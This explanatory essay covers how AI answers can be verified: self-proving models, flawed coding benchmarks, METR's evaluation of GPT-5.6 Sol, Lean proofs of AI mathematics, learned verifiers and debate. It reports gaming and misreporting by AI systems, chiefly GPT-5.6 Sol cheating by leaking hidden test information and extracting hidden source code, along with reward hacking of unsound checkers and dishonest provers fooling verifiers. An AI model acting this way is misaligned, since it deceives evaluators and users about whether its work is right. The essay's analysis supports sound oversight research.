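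The argument from execution to correctness fails for large language models because it requires a proof that the program is right on every input, and nobody has one for such a model. A customer who accepts a proof of inference knows that the provider didn't substitute a cheaper model, but the model's answer may still be wrong.

### Average accuracy and a single answer

Developers usually cite test scores as evidence that their models answer correctly. Amit and colleagues describe a student, Bob, who asks a language model an algebra question and gets the answer 42. Bob knows that the model scored 90 percent on algebra tests, so he knows how often it is right on questions like those in the tests, but not whether 42 is right.

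In their definition, a model F is α-correct if

Pr[F(x) = F*(x)] ≥ α,

where F* is the ground-truth function. The probability depends on how the tester picks x, so the same model can have different scores for different users.

Suppose a model computes greatest common divisors, and a tester picks numbers up to 10,000 so that one, two, three and four digits are equally likely. Both numbers have four digits in one pair out of 16. If the model is wrong on 3.2 percent of those pairs and right on all others, it scores 99.8 percent. A customer whose numbers are spread evenly up to 10,000 will have two four-digit numbers about 81 percent of the time. For that customer, the model will be wrong on about 2.6 percent of pairs, 13 times the error rate in the test.

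### Self-proving models

Amit and colleagues propose training a model to prove to a verifier that each of its answers is correct. Someone designs the verifier V by hand for one ground-truth function and proves that V is complete and sound. The model receives an input x, gives an answer y, and replies to any queries from V. The model's verifiability is the probability that V accepts, averaged over the inputs, and a model is β-self-proving if this probability is at least β.

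Verifiability sets a lower limit on correctness. When V accepts, either the answer is right or the model has fooled V, and soundness limits the probability of being fooled to s. Therefore

β ≤ Pr[V accepts] ≤ Pr[y is right] + s,

so the model is right with probability at least β − s. If V accepts 96 percent of a model's answers and has a soundness error of 1 percent, at least 95 percent of the answers are right. Nobody needs an answer key to work this out.

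That figure is still an average. Soundness helps Bob more because it holds for every input and every model, including one trained to deceive him. If V rejects the answer 42, he can ask the model again or find a better model.

The soundness error s limits the chance that V accepts a given wrong answer, but the chance that an accepted answer is wrong can be much higher. Suppose s is 1 percent and a model is right on one question in a thousand. Out of 1,000 answers, V accepts the one right answer and may accept about ten wrong ones, so most of the accepted answers could be wrong. Running the check three times independently, with new random questions each time, reduces the soundness error to one in a million. V would then be unlikely to accept any of the 999 wrong answers.

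### A network that proves greatest common divisors

To test the idea, Amit and colleagues trained a transformer with 6.3 million weights to compute greatest common divisors of numbers up to 10,000, with the Bézout check as the verifier. The network had to give the divisor followed by a valid pair of coefficients. They compared three methods of training:

- In transcript learning, the network learns from examples that contain an input, the right answer and valid coefficients.
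- In reinforcement learning from verifier feedback, the network writes its own answers and coefficients. Whenever the verifier accepts, the training makes that output more likely. The network must already succeed sometimes, so it goes through transcript learning first.
- In annotated transcript learning, the examples also contain intermediate steps of the extended Euclidean algorithm, which the network learns to write out before the coefficients.

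They tested the networks on 1,000 pairs that were not in the training data.

| Training | Right answers | Answers with a valid proof | Right but unproved |
|---|---|---|---|
| answers only | 99.8% | none | 99.8% |
| transcript learning | 98.8% | 60.3% | 38.5% |
| transcript learning, then verifier feedback | 98.9% | 78.3% | 20.6% |
| annotated transcript learning | 98.6% | 96.0% | 2.6% |

The Bézout check has a soundness error of 0, so every answer with a valid proof is right. The last column is the difference between the two columns before it.

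After transcript learning alone, the verifier rejects 397 of every 1,000 answers, and 385 of the rejected answers are right. A rejection is therefore very weak evidence that an answer is wrong.

The coefficients may be harder for the network to find than the divisor because it can't use the same shortcuts. Amit and colleagues wrote the numbers in base 210, which is 2 × 3 × 5 × 7, so the last digit shows whether a number is divisible by 2, 3, 5 or 7. This often helps the network find the divisor. But the coefficients depend on all the digits, and the verifier rejects a coefficient that is off by one.

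Annotation worked best, and each annotated run took about 75 minutes, compared with a month and four days for the run with verifier feedback. The annotated networks' examples showed only a limited number of steps of Euclid's algorithm, but the networks proved answers for more pairs than that many steps could solve, so they did more than copy the algorithm.

The experiment shows that a network can learn to supply certificates, but it used a problem that Euclid's algorithm already solves perfectly. Each new problem needs its own verifier and, with present methods, a separately trained model.

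### Training on a checker's verdicts

Developers now train large language models with a similar method, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model attempts a task, an automatic checker marks the attempt, and the training makes successful attempts more likely. Amit and colleagues describe the method as their verifier feedback with an added penalty for moving too far from the original model. They cite applications in medical reasoning, computer vision and robotics.

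This training increases the probability that the checker accepts, which has two parts:

Pr[accept] = Pr[right and accepted] + Pr[wrong and accepted].

If the checker is sound, the second part is tiny and the model can improve its reward only by giving more right answers. If the checker is unsound, training can increase either part. Suppose a checker for greatest common divisors tests only whether the answer divides both numbers. A model that always answers 1 would earn the full reward on every pair, and answering 1 is much easier to learn than Euclid's algorithm.

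Checkers for other tasks are often weaker than the Bézout check. A checker that compares only the last line of a solution with an answer key will accept a correct number reached by bad reasoning. For programming tasks, the checker usually runs a set of tests, which take the place of the relation R(x, y). Unless somebody runs the checker again when the model is in use, the user gets an unchecked answer.

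### Coding benchmarks with faulty tests

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems that developers have widely used to measure their models. Each problem comes from a bug reported in an open-source Python project. The model reads the report and changes the code, and the change passes if it satisfies tests that the model can't see. OpenAI released the set in 2024 after experts reviewed 1,699 candidate problems.

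OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of these problems, which OpenAI's model o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4 percent:

- In 35.5 percent, the tests demanded details of one particular solution. For example, one set of tests looked for a function called get_annotation, a name that the problem never mentioned.
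- In 18.8 percent, the tests covered requirements that the problem left out. One problem described a single fault, but its tests came from a change that had fixed three.
- The remaining 5.1 percent had other faults.

These percentages amount to 82 problems. OpenAI chose problems that models often failed, so the rate for the whole set may be lower. But 82 problems are already 16.4 percent of the 500, so a model that solved only the others would score 83.6 percent. The best score at the time was 80.9 percent, which left little room for real improvement.

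Some models passed tests that they had almost no chance of passing from the problem descriptions alone. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered nearly impossible. One task's tests required a parameter called edit_only, and GPT-5.2's written reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the software's later history. All the leading models that OpenAI tested could reproduce details of some problems or their official solutions from memory.

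OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, then withdrew that recommendation after auditing the benchmark too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of the benchmark's 731 public problems are broken. An automatic filter flagged 286 problems as suspicious. AI agents working with a researcher judged 200 of those 286 to be broken, while a separate group of engineers judged 249 of them to be broken. Neither group examined the other 445 problems, which may contain more faults.

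Some of the SWE-bench Pro tests checked too little, so an incomplete solution could pass. The engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4 percent of the benchmark's problems, and the agents chose it in 4.1 percent. Tests that check too little violate soundness and raise a model's score, while tests that are too strict violate completeness and lower it.

The best score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. If 30 percent of the problems are broken, only 70 percent are sound, so the best model must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. It may have submitted incomplete solutions, guessed unstated requirements or recalled answers from memory, and the score doesn't show which.

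### Scoring a model that cheats

A model can also pass a test by attacking it. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found this when it tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long a skilled person would need.

METR counts it as cheating if a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected rate of any public model that METR had evaluated with the same setup. In one task it put code into its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The time horizon depends on how METR scores these attempts:

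| Scoring of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| as successes | more than 270 hours | outside the range that the tasks measure reliably |

All three rows use the same runs of the same model but differ in what counts as a right answer. A proof of execution for each run would therefore be valid in every row and would not help anyone choose between them.

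METR's standard method is to score cheating as failure, but it doesn't consider any of the three estimates robust. The lowest estimate could be too low, since the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it had tried, or too high if METR missed some of the cheating. METR relied on other evidence, including benchmark scores from OpenAI, to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. OpenAI had the right to review and approve the report, although METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

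### Mathematics written by AI

Mathematical proofs allow a stricter check than a set of tests, but long proofs are hard for people to check. The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask* reports that referees spent years on Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, and could not certify all of it. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) reports that the correctness of an AI model's attempts at ten research problems is hard to establish without expert review.

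Hales used computers to check his proof. Mathematicians now often use Lean, a programming language that Leonardo de Moura developed at Microsoft Research in 2013. They write the theorem and its proof in Lean, and the computer checks every step in the same way whether a person or an AI model wrote the proof.

An accepted proof certifies the theorem as written in Lean, so people still have to judge whether that is the theorem they meant. For example, the twin prime conjecture says that there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. A correct translation is:

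For every n there is a p such that p > n and both p and p + 2 are prime.

Suppose the translator writes "if" instead of "and":

For every n there is a p such that if p > n, then both p and p + 2 are prime.

The second statement is trivial. Let p = n. Then p > n is false, and in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. Lean would accept a very short proof of it, but that proof would establish nothing about twin primes.

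Someone relying on a Lean proof therefore has to read the theorem and the definitions it uses, but can skip the proof. They should also check that the proof adds no new axioms and doesn't contain the keyword "sorry", which tells Lean to accept a step without proof.

### OpenAI's manuscripts of October 2026

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. The manuscripts came from an evaluation with about 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42 percent of the main results have Lean proofs.

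A day later OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts. A wrong sign had invalidated an argument in one and a construction in the two that depended on it. OpenAI also revised 14 others. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found the problems, while Infobae credits outside experts. Lean is good at catching mistakes like a wrong sign.

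Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the manuscripts to be right or fixable but thinks some contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is mainly worried about those without Lean proofs. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his field. Only seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a Lean proof.

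Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the problems that the model failed to solve. A Lean proof of the right theorem is valid however many attempts came before it, so these failures don't affect results that have one. For manuscripts without such a proof, the failures would help readers estimate how often the model is wrong.

### A Lean proof that differs from the paper

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that the same model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions. OpenAI published a written proof that they don't, together with a Lean proof. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) argues that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the written one.

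Proving a theorem in Lean is different from translating a whole text into Lean. If people have translated the theorem's statement correctly, any proof that Lean accepts will establish it. But the AI system may have replaced a faulty step of the written argument with a different one that works. The theorem would then be true even though the written proof was wrong.

Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. OpenAI replies that its models may have found two different proofs. If both are right, the main result holds, but mathematicians who read the paper to learn why it is true can't rely on the Lean check, because it was done on a different proof.

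Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical writing is harder than the halting problem, the task of deciding whether any given program will eventually stop. No computer can solve the halting problem in every case, so no program can faithfully translate every mathematical text. Mathematicians can still agree on the translation of a particular theorem, especially a short one.

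On 26 October OpenAI announced three more results. It is withholding one of the proofs, which is 1,147 pages long and concerns the Yang–Mills theory of particle physics, while a committee of five physicists considers what to do with it. Outsiders can't check that result until they see at least the formal theorem and its proof.

People can also miss what a theorem proves. Fraza's *Штучний інтелект OpenAI несподівано розв'язав складну математичну задачу* reports that outside researchers examined an OpenAI proof about logic circuits and found that it solved a harder problem than the one the model was given. The article is a second-hand account of a *New Scientist* story from December.

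### Verifiers that learn

Many questions have no standard that anyone could write in Lean, such as whether a program does what a paragraph of English asks for, or whether a contract lets a tenant leave early. For these questions, researchers have tried replacing the hand-made verifier with a neural network trained to judge answers.

*Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) studies prover-verifier games, in which a weak but trusted network, the verifier, questions a stronger, untrusted one, the prover, and then decides whether to accept its claim. Researchers train the verifier on examples labelled to show which claims are true, so the labels are the standard of correctness. If the people who label the examples share a misunderstanding, the verifier will learn it.

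Nobody proves such a verifier sound, and training does not guarantee soundness either, although a verifier that keeps losing to a clever prover may learn to resist it. Hammond and Adam-Day show this for the simplest game, where the prover sends one message and the verifier decides. They consider an equilibrium in which the verifier commits first to the strategy that works out best for it once the prover has responded in its own interest. For some problems, being in this equilibrium is neither necessary nor sufficient for a verifier and prover to form a valid proof system.

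Training a verifier to make fewer mistakes on average can also leave it vulnerable to rare tricks. Suppose one input in a thousand contains a trick that always fools the verifier. The verifier can still be right 99.9 percent of the time, but a dishonest prover who discovers the trick can use it in every conversation. Hammond and Adam-Day also consider training the verifier to improve its worst result among the examples, which helps only if the examples include the trick or something like it.

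### Debate

In 2018 Irving and colleagues proposed having two AI systems argue for opposing answers in front of a judge, who may be a person. They hoped that a false argument would have a weak point that the opponent would expose. In theory, debate can settle the same questions as interactive proofs, those in PSPACE.

Suppose two systems debate whether a tenant can leave early under a 200-page contract. One quotes clause 12, which allows it, and the other quotes clause 90, which makes an exception for tenants who are behind with the rent. The judge has to read two clauses instead of 200 pages. But if this tenant has paid the rent and still owes a late fee, the judge has to decide whether the exception applies. A referee can settle a disagreement between two servers by carrying out one step of the program, but in this debate the judge's opinion is the only standard, unless the parties take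 the contract to court.

In a 2024 study summarised by Hammond and Adam-Day, Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, debate can verify any polynomial-time computation using only a fixed number of human judgements. This is the strongest theoretical argument for debate, because it means that people could oversee very long pieces of work. But the proof doesn't show that their judgements would be right.

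The experiments give more modest support. Kenton and colleagues found that judges did better with a debate than with a single adviser, but only slightly better than they did alone. They suggested this may be because they had not trained their models to debate. Arnesen and colleagues trained theirs, though they tested only question answering, and found that the training made judges more accurate with debates but not with a single adviser. Kirchner and colleagues used a prover-verifier game instead of a debate. As training continued, the helpful prover became more accurate and the verifier became harder to fool.

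Researchers can measure a judge's accuracy only on questions whose answers they know. They make these questions hard by withholding information from the judge or by using a weaker model as the judge. Anyone who relies on debate for a question that nobody can answer has to assume that the judge will be as accurate on it. If debaters learn an argument that misleads judges only on such questions, the measured accuracy will stay the same.
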